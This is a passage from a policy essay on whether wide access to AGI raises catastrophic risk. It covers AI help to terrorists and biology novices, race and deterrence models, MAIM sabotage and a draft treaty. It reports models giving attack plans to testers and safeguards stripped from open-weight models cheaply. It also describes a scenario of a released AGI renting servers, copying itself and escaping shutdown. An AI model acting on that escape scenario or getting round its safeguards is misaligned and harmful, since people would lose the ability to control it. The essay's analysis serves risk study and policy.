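Wars could spread these skills further. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* estimates that more wars outside the great powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, but this is very uncertain, especially for biological attacks.

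The leading companies' safeguards have not reliably prevented such help. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with terrorism-related requests. According to ICCT, a third of the models gave answers that would help terrorists. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported that three in five failed the test, presumably by a different standard.

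Someone would still have to carry out a plan that a model produces. Tests of this kind show what a model will output. To show uplift, which is how much a tool adds to what people could already do, researchers also have to compare that output with what a determined person could find elsewhere.

Several specialists expect AI to have modest effects on terrorism. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effects, with propaganda and recruitment among the areas that change most. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center, argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical. Terrorists have historically avoided more sophisticated inventions in favor of technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt.

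This is a good argument about today's AI, but it could support the opposite conclusion if AGI were widely available. Dynamite was a sophisticated invention that became cheap and easy to use, and it helped give rise to modern terrorism. An AGI that anyone could download and instruct in ordinary language would meet all four conditions. Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, reject both alarm and complacency. They point out that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State are highly decentralised and inspire many attackers who act alone, which makes tools that simplify planning especially useful to them.

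### Does AI help beginners in a laboratory?

For biological weapons, the best evidence comes from controlled trials. Researchers usually give one group internet access and another group internet access plus an AI model, then compare how well the two groups do.

Two trials from 2024 found that AI assistance had little effect. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND), teams playing attackers planned an operation over seven weeks. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, OpenAI tested biologists and students on questions about making a biological threat. Later trials of written work found much larger effects. Anthropic reported one in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported another. *Measuring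 Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) then tested novices in a real laboratory.

| Trial | Participants | Task | AI model | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Teams of three | Plan an attack | Two models from 2023 | No significant difference |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students | Answer questions | GPT-4 | Up 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
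| Anthropic | Small groups | Write a plan within two days | Claude Opus 4 | Average score of 63%, against 25% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices | Solve biology problems on a computer | Leading models of 2025 | About four times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Carry out laboratory procedures | Leading models of mid-2025 | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without |

The trials from 2025 onwards suggest AI had become much better at helping people with the written part of the work than with the physical part. This fits Danzig's view that growing organisms takes a hands-on feel.

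Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI on tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. The percentages in the table amount to about four people who finished with AI and five without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the share who finished, a trial this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of showing a statistically significant difference.

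People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. A 1.4-fold gain is small for one task, but the same gain at each of five independent steps would make completing the whole chain more than five times as likely. The number of people who finished showed no increase of that size, so perhaps the true gain was smaller or the steps were not independent.

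In this trial, the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in a few weeks, even in a proper laboratory. Open-weight models trail the frontier by months, so models about as good as those are now free to download, and the trial is some reassurance about them.

It is much less reassuring about stronger models. Many laboratory mistakes are visible, and AI is getting better at interpreting images. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that scores on a test of visual and spatial reasoning, based on 60 photographs of furniture assembly, rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Assembling furniture is much simpler than growing a virus, but a model that can follow physical work from photographs can offer help that a text-only model cannot. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites a CNAS warning that AI that can diagnose failed experiments could help non-state groups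 acquire biological agents sooner.

Novices may also have used the models badly. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them. A person who doesn't know which questions to ask gets less help from a chatbot than it could provide. An AGI that took the lead might close that gap, even with no more knowledge of biology than current models have.

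A real attack could be harder or easier than the trials. Participants in the laboratory trial had legal access to equipment and materials, which an attacker would need to obtain without attracting attention. But they were also beginners with a few weeks and no strong motive, while a group like Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and years to work. No trial has tested whether AI helps that kind of group. And none could test the step Montague identified as hardest, finding out how a new organism would spread, without doing something very dangerous.

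In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the risk of an epidemic caused by people. Most of them had doctorates, commonly in biology or medicine. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of ability. Over ten years, those rates amount to a 3% chance and a 14% chance. The institute also found that the experts underestimated what existing models could do, so the higher figure may apply sooner than they expected. That figure is still a considered guess about an event with almost no precedents.

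### Forecasting the first major attack

Nobody has yet misused a system that experts agree is AGI, and simply extrapolating from the cases so far is not a reliable way to predict what such misuse would look like. Even a few years without harm would not show whether attacks would later rise sharply, once a better model supplied the one step attackers still lacked, or stay rare because defenders with AGI had blocked them by then.

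Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, examines the growing risk that open-source AI will spread among malicious non-state groups, and why policy has not kept up. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published the study in autumn 2026. A year earlier, UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a project on how malicious actors could get hold of AI, and on whether existing non-proliferation and arms control arrangements could help. That project focuses on access. The plots and trials above suggest that access is often easy, at least for today's models, and that what people manage to do with it varies much more.

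*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, starts from the premise that an attack has already happened and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments made it possible. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may occur. Juelich co-wrote the paper, so it is not wholly independent of the Boko Haram research.

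Another author, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, explained some of their reasoning in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* He and his co-authors define a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They chose these thresholds because some laws on frontier AI use similar ones. Casper expects that the model involved will probably be either open-weight or closed with poor safeguards.

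That forecast is broad, since it rules out only closed models with good safeguards, but a major terrorist attack using such a model would prove it wrong. An attack like that would suggest that safeguards matter less than Casper thinks, and that keeping weights private protects people less than many hope. Investigators would first have to find out which model the attackers had used, which could be difficult if they had run it on their own computers.

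The definition is also open to dispute. The Binance theft cost six times the financial threshold, but it would not count as terrorism because the thieves apparently wanted money for a state. The threshold for deaths is very low compared with the death tolls that Bostrom and Sotos had in mind. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would count as a major event, but terrorists have killed far more people without AI. To judge whether AI had enabled small groups to carry out mass killings, investigators would need to know what the attackers could have done without it.

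## Would many builders take more risks than a few governments?

A developer in a hurry could skip tests, switch on an AGI it cannot control and, without meaning to, do as much harm as a terrorist. More builders would probably make such accidents more likely, mainly because any one of them can go ahead when the rest would wait. But two governments that fear each other could also be very careless, and under some assumptions they would be more dangerous than several start-ups.

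### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability *1 − s* and otherwise works as intended.

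A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e = 0* the teams don't care who wins, and at *e = 1* a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

*µ* measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If *µ* is 5, the more capable team usually wins even against a rival that does this, but if *µ* is 1, a reckless team can often beat a more capable one.

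Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a *1/n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s × e* to it. The cost is an extra risk of *ε* in the *1/n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

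*s = µ / (e × n)*

With *µ = 1* and *e = 1*, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it gives less weight to what would happen if it won with an unsafe AI.

The danger is lower when capability matters more and the teams are less hostile. With *µ = 5* and *e = 0.5*, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

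| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |
| 20 | 50% | 55% | 58% |

The race is more dangerous when every team knows its position relative to the others. The leader then chooses a safety level of *Δ/e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team, or complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*. Extra teams tend to shrink that lead.

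Going from two teams to five lowers the danger only in the middle column. There, a team takes risks only if it knows it is weak, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Armstrong and colleagues present this as an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. But with *e = 1* instead of 0.5, the same change would raise the risk from 5% to 17%. Even with *e = 0.5*, the risk is lowest at four teams, reaches 10% at nine and keeps rising towards 100%. Extra teams therefore reduce the danger only if there are few of them, they aren't bitter rivals, they don't know each other's strength and capability matters much more than cutting corners. A world with wide access to AGI would have far too many builders to meet the first condition.

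The model assumes, however, that new entrants are on average as capable as the other teams. A thousand hobbyists with no hope of winning wouldn't lead the front-runner to drop its precautions. They would matter if copying brought them within a few months of the frontier, as it has brought open-weight models. Copying also makes the teams' capabilities more alike, which in the model lowers *µ* and increases the danger.

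*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 study, provides some evidence that people behave roughly as the model predicts. Human players chose between safe and unsafe development, and being behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. A reckless loser does no harm if the race ends with the first AI, but in a wide-access world the losers would presumably switch on their systems too. If a hundred builders each had an independent 1% chance of losing control, the chance of at least one such accident would be 63%, compared with 27% for three governments with a 10% chance each.

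### Can rivals stop together?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and presents a model to explain the difficulty.

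Two firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. Progress raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would end all profits for both, and this risk may grow as the leading system advances. A firm that stops keeps earning money from what it has already built. If its rival's technology stays the same, a firm gains by continuing as long as the percentage by which progress raises its profits each year exceeds the yearly risk of disaster. For example, if progress raised profits by 10% a year, the firm would continue at a 4% yearly risk but not at 12%.

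If each firm can see at once when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, neither goes past the point where the risk starts to outweigh the gain. Either can safely stop there, because the other will see this and then do best by stopping too. Fudenberg and Koh note that the same reasoning holds for any number of firms.

A large number of builders need not cause a disaster if they can all see and trust each other. But firms may race until disaster is certain if they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, or if each thinks its rival is too likely to be one that never stops. Small builders would make both problems worse, since they are harder to watch and each firm would have to trust more rivals. If each rival had a 95% chance of being willing to stop, a firm with one rival could be fairly confident, but with fifty rivals the chance that all of them would stop is only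 8%.

Governments have a similar problem with secrecy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that the longer a developer can hide its progress, the more tempted it is to break an agreement to go slowly, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A secret state programme could hide its progress for longer than a company that has to sell products.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that only the most advanced system is dangerous. If that is right, the leaders could stop and ignore everyone behind them until somebody caught up. But stopping the leaders is not enough if an older AGI can also escape control.

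### The most optimistic builder decides

The builders in these models care about winning, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that the unilateralist's curse arises even if everyone cares only about the common good. Suppose that any one of *N* people can take an action that affects everybody. Each estimates the action's value, with some error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Whether the action happens therefore depends on the highest estimate, which is probably too high.

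Let the action's true value be *V* and let *F(−V)* be the chance that one person correctly sees that a harmful action is harmful. If the errors are independent, the chance that somebody goes ahead anyway is

*1 − F(−V)^N*

The table assumes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, an idea with a true value of −1 is bad, but a well-meaning person could easily misjudge it, while one at −3 is so bad that almost everybody would recognise it as terrible.

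| Number who can act | Chance that someone acts, true value −1 | Chance that someone acts, true value −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 79% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 74% |

If the action is switching on a new AGI or publishing its weights, limiting the decision to nine governments would prevent most of the terrible mistakes that a thousand builders would make. It would help much less with close decisions, because even among nine independent judges, at least one would be wrong most of the time. The figures for terrible ideas depend heavily on the assumption that errors are normally distributed, and real people may make extreme errors more often than that assumption predicts.

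The curse is worse when nobody can undo the action. A developer may be able to switch off an AGI running in an isolated data centre, but cannot recall its weights after publishing them. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so earlier. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they destroyed large areas of farmland.

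Developers could reduce the problem by sharing their evidence or by voting. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until they agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Common safety tests would also help, because builders who rely on the same test wouldn't each make a separate judgment that could be wrong, but a flaw in the test would mislead them all.

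A sensible builder could also correct for the curse on their own. In one example in the paper, if two people can act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, each should require an estimate of 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues on similar grounds that the curse is not an inevitable flaw of collective action, since people who know they are fallible will be more cautious. But a builder needs to know roughly how many others could act, which would be hard if access to AGI were wide. Someone who expects to get rich from an AGI also has a reason to trust a favourable estimate.

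*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without general consent. Bostrom and colleagues accept that much progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They also mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected.

If everyone has a veto, the group will tend to block useful systems. If nine governments all had to approve an AGI whose true value was +1, and each made the same kind of error as before, they would approve it only 21% of the time. A state-only world with strict joint control might therefore avoid some disasters but also lose many useful systems.

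### Can careful builders protect everyone else?

A careful developer's precautions do little good if other people can remove them. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that people would remove them soon after an AGI's release, whether the developer published the weights or somebody stole them. Users can already strip the safeguards from open-weight models. Stripping them from Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees.

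The essay compares a released AGI to an invasive species such as the cane toad. The AGI could earn money, rent servers and run copies of itself on them. It might also improve its own design. Once it was well established, nobody could switch it off. Over time it could take over most decisions without open conflict, because companies and governments would find it more efficient than their staff.

The Llama example supports only part of this argument, because a model that no longer refuses requests is mostly just more obedient to its user. For a loss of control, the AGI must also either already have goals that its safeguards were holding back, or be given such goals by somebody, through carelessness or for fun. With thousands of copies in circulation, somebody probably would try. It is much less certain that the AGI could then survive and spread, particularly if it had few chips.

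The main objection is that careful builders might get AGI first and use it to contain careless builders who come later. Their systems could fix security holes and look for stolen computing power. If the careful builders controlled most of the world's data centres, they could run thousands of copies of their AGI against each rogue copy. AI Frontiers concedes that AGI could help with defence but replies that the United States and its allies already have excellent experts, so they would be worse off if AGI gave everyone similar abilities. This reply doesn't account for the advantage of having far more chips on which to run the same AGI.

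Containment would still require the early AGIs themselves to be under control. Their owners would also need enough time to prepare before others caught up, and the current lag of open-weight models suggests they would have months. Defence would have to be feasible too, which is doubtful in biology. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a race between two countries, assumes in its baseline that the first to finish ends the danger from both, for example through a defensive intervention. Because the model assumes this outcome, it is no evidence that it would happen. A country able to shut down every careless AGI project in the world could also shut down the careful ones, so containment could turn into a seizure of power.

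### Why governments might race harder

Companies race for customers and profits, while governments may believe they are racing for survival. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows when such stakes would lead two countries to neglect safety. Governments also have more money than companies and more ways to keep secrets.

In their model, the country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by spending less on safety. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is less than half. Both countries will accelerate, whatever they expect the other to do, if

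*(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c*

As an invented example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.25. A country then gains 20 by accelerating against a cautious rival, so both countries race if the harm from the added risk is below 20. If the harm is greater, both do best by going slowly together, but they can still end up racing, because once one country accelerates, the other faces the added risk anyway and may as well try to win.

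The prospect of a larger catastrophe therefore doesn't deter a country that expects its rival to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and contrasts it with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a country that holds its fire helps prevent the war, so the prospect of a worse war makes it more cautious. A country that pauses its AGI programme isn't protected from catastrophe if its rival continues. The result depends on the assumption that whoever gets a controllable AGI first will completely dominate everyone else.

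Governments are the actors most likely to believe that they must not fall behind in building AGI. A government that believed this might accept a substantial risk of losing control of the technology. Few company directors could openly defend that risk to their shareholders, although some might take it without saying so. A company can also run out of money or lose its investors' confidence, while a government can keep paying for a project it considers vital.

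The first atomic bomb shows how a government project can outlast the reason for it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, discovered that a chain reaction might be possible and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb and told colleagues about his discovery. According to Bostrom et al., this started the British programme. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, because he thought he had overestimated the German threat, but the project continued.

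*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest game, which is played once, both countries would grow most if they cooperated. But each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of striking first. Each addition makes the rivalry more intense and less stable.

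The effect of repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps rivals cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. Abraham and colleagues find that it can also help in an AGI race if AGI is probably still many rounds away and slow development brings large benefits in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, builders have fewer rounds of those benefits to lose, so they are more tempted to accelerate.

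Root's last game adds dangers that build up and threaten both countries, including misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of AGI to others. These could give the two governments a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. Small actors might therefore calm the race between governments by giving them a common problem, at least while the governments could still limit AGI's spread. Katzke and Futerman (2024) are also fairly optimistic, calling the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same.

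Experts disagree about whether speed itself is the problem. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage argues that rivalry is already making companies cut corners and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Sarah Kreps, in the same publication, sees more danger in a long period when governments don't know what their rivals have, and thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war. Kreps's argument concerns war more than accidents, however, and a fast race leaves less time to find out whether a system is safe. Her argument also depends on openness, which governments in a race have strong reasons to avoid.

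None of this shows that wide access would be safer. Governments could still race in a wide-access world, and small builders' accidents would add to the governments' own. Wide access would reduce the overall danger only if it made governments less eager to win the race.

### Does cheap imitation weaken the race?

Easy copying might reduce risk-taking, because there is less reason to rush for a lead that will soon disappear. In the example above, suppose that copying lets the second country get 80 instead of 20. A country then gains only 5 by accelerating against a cautious rival, so both countries could go slowly if accelerating has a downside greater than 5. Abraham and colleagues add that the game would change completely if it were better to come second, for example because the follower could learn from the leader's mistakes.

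A lead in AI may well be short-lived. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that advantages in AI disappear much faster than people assume when they talk of an arms race, partly because computing has become so much more efficient.

But a leader with close rivals has less time to be careful. If making an AGI safe took six months of extra work, a developer with a four-month lead would lose that lead by doing it. In the Armstrong model, when all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety is *Δ/e*, where *Δ* is its lead and *e* is enmity, or how bad it is to lose. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety would be 0.4. If imitation halved the lead, safety would fall to 0.2. If imitation also halved enmity, by letting the losers share in the result, safety would return to 0.4. In this model, then, imitation lowers safety only if it reduces the lead by a larger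 proportion than it reduces enmity.

Companies have not slowed down so far. The leading companies' spending has grown enormously, even though open-weight models regularly catch up within months. Perhaps a lead of a few months is worth billions of dollars, or each company hopes that its next lead will last. Splitting up the industry may also make matters worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) shows that it shifts a fixed pool of the industry's resources towards speed.

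The prospect of copying a rival's AGI would reassure governments less than companies. A government would have to believe that it could still copy the AGI once its rival had built it. If the first AGI could improve itself quickly or disable other countries' projects, the follower might never get the chance, so even a lead of a few weeks would be worth a great risk. A government would be most reassured if it already had a copy nearly as good as its rival's AGI, but if that copy came from an open release, the least careful builders in the world could get it too.

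## Would deterrence and treaties still work?

A government that fears a rival's AGI can threaten the rival, or the two can agree on limits and check that both respect them. These approaches might restrain a few governments that need huge data centres, but they would not do much about small groups that could build or copy AGI with little hardware. Such groups would also make it harder for governments to trust or deter each other, though they might give rival governments a reason to cooperate.

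### What deterrence needs

To deter someone, a government has to know whom to threaten, have something of theirs to threaten, and expect them to weigh the costs. Suppose that an attacker would gain *G*, that the victim would identify the attacker with probability *q*, and that the punishment would cost the attacker *L*. An attacker who weighs costs holds back if

*q × L > G*

If an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 if punished, the threat of punishment works as long as the chance of identification is above 10%. A government that launches a missile will almost certainly be identified, and it has cities, an army and its own survival to lose. A gang that attacks through hijacked computers might have only a 5% chance of being identified, which is too low for the threat to work. Someone in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual may expect to die in the attack, so their loss from punishment,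 *L*, is close to zero and even certain identification wouldn't deter them.

Deterrence can still work on many small actors. Extortionists, for example, want to stay free and spend the money, so the threat of prison can deter them if the police can find them. But AI may make them harder to find. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that victims might struggle to trace AI-assisted cyberattacks, which could encourage attackers and raise the risk of escalation between great powers.

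### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The same paper contains the best-known plan for deterrence between governments with advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They call the plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could still destroy the other after a surprise attack. Under MAIM, governments threaten to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance.

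Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have both a strong motive and the means to stop a country that races ahead in AI. If that country loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it could dominate everyone else. Their example of an escalation ladder begins with spying on developers, followed by covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run so that the finished model performs badly. After that come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then missile strikes, and finally a wider conflict. The researchers think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary, because a government that expects sabotage has little reason to make a bid for dominance. They believe the United States and China are already in this position.

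Sabotage has several stages, and each is easier when the target is a large data centre. The first is finding the project. Satellites can spot an undeclared data centre, but not a few graphics cards in a flat. A government with a 95% chance of finding any given project would find both of two projects 90% of the time, but all of a hundred less than 1% of the time.

The saboteur must then decide whether the project is dangerous or just serves chatbots to the public. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. That could work with a known rival, but a government can't demand to inspect a group it has never heard of.

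Deterrence also requires that the project be unable to protect itself. No one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. A small group, however, could move its computers or keep them in a city, where an attack might kill the neighbours. Proponents of this kind of deterrence want governments to put large data centres in remote places to avoid that risk.

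Finally, the damage from sabotage has to last. Replacing a wrecked data centre takes a lot of money and time, but a group with a backup of its weights could buy or rent new chips within days. Sabotaging a training run is also useless once somebody has copied the finished model. The example ladder includes stealing a rival's weights as a form of covert sabotage, which would create another copy that could leak.

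Hendrycks and colleagues accept that MAIM works only if destabilising AI stays in the hands of "rational actors", because extremists with large numbers of chips might ignore even the clearest threat. They therefore have a separate policy, nonproliferation, for "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorists and small pariah states. It limits what these actors are able to do through controls on chips, security for weights and safeguards on models (see the next section), whereas deterrence is supposed to restrain what the superpowers intend to do.

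This division of labour makes sense while AGI needs enormous resources. If it didn't, security would depend almost entirely on the nonproliferation policy, and its controls on chips would be least effective when they mattered most. The paper does consider a future in which AI development is less centralised or needs less compute. It suggests that AI inspectors could then check a site's code without revealing its secrets, but somebody would still have to know which sites to inspect.

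### Is MAIM stable even between superpowers?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that governments cannot observe each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work, partly because counting chips and data centres would miss a breakthrough in algorithms. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that governments can spy on people as well as buildings, which partly answers this objection. It suggests that at most AI companies, one unknown flaw in the staff's phones or messaging software would be enough to do this. This is plausible for today's companies but less so for a secret military project, and it doesn't help with a group that governments don't know about.

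It is also unclear whether the threat of sabotage calms a rivalry or inflames it. In Root's model of the United States and China, the option of striking first makes the rivalry less stable. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that governments must work to keep deterrence stable, by making their escalation ladders clear to each other and agreeing not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope it will push governments towards inspections.

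The plan for covert sabotage seems to work against this. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, which the plan treats as useful cover for an attack. But this also means that an accident can be mistaken for sabotage. If AGI were widely available, a gang with a copied system might cripple a data centre's cooling, and the owner's government would probably suspect its main rival first. Small actors could then start a conflict between superpowers that had been deterring each other.

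### A draft treaty and its numbers

A treaty could avoid some of this by replacing spying with agreed inspections. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) provide a full draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops progress towards ASI, possibly for decades, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. People could go on using existing models.

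The draft sets these limits on hardware:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Smaller training runs need neither.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal. An H100 does roughly a thousand trillion operations a second. Someone cheating with an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s running constantly would pass the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

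Both limits depend on how much ability a given amount of compute buys. Scher and colleagues use the common estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. If that continued under the treaty, the limits would have to shrink at the same rate to keep out the same systems:

| Years after signing | Ban training above | Monitor training above | Chips allowed outside monitored sites |
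|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²¹ | 5 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | Fewer than 2 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 3.7 × 10²⁰ | Less than 1 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | Less than a tenth of 1 |

After two and a half years, a single H100 would be over the limit. After five years, a developer would need permission for a training run that one H100 could finish in half a day. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

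The table may be too pessimistic about very small runs, which seem to gain much less from better algorithms than large ones do. It may also be too optimistic, because MIRI's other study gives a 16-fold annual improvement in algorithms as its lower estimate. At that rate, the allowance would fall from 16 chips to one in a year.

Drafters of such treaties know that the limits would have to change. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of several proposals, describes one in which governments would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. If the threshold had to fall by a factor of three each year, a limit set at one annual meeting would be three times too high by the next. Each cut would also put more people under supervision, so it would probably be harder to agree on than the one before.

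### Why the treaty also limits research

To keep the limits from shrinking like this, the draft bans research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade inspections. The ban addresses sudden jumps in algorithms as well as steady progress. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A completely different kind of AI might need far less compute than today's, as Byrnes expects, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would not survive that.

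They think the ban is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest somebody had done forbidden research.

The research ban would also have to be stricter if less hardware were enough. As long as frontier experiments need monitored data centres, inspectors can catch a forbidden idea when somebody tests it at scale. If a few chips were enough, inspectors would have to watch the researchers themselves, and many more of them, including hobbyists and people in neighbouring fields such as neuroscience. The draft already allows the ban to be extended to other kinds of AI that look likely to lead to ASI. If AI agents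 could do the research, a count of skilled people would be almost meaningless.

The draft mainly controls training, so it also assumes that nobody has yet trained a model that is dangerous just to run. If someone had, Scher and colleagues say, governments would also need controls on running models, which would be more invasive. Once thousands of people had downloaded an AGI, a ban on large training runs could keep them from building a better one, but they could still run the one they had.

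The draft also needs almost everyone to take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next actor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The coalition would therefore restrict chip exports to outsiders, impose sanctions on them and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects.

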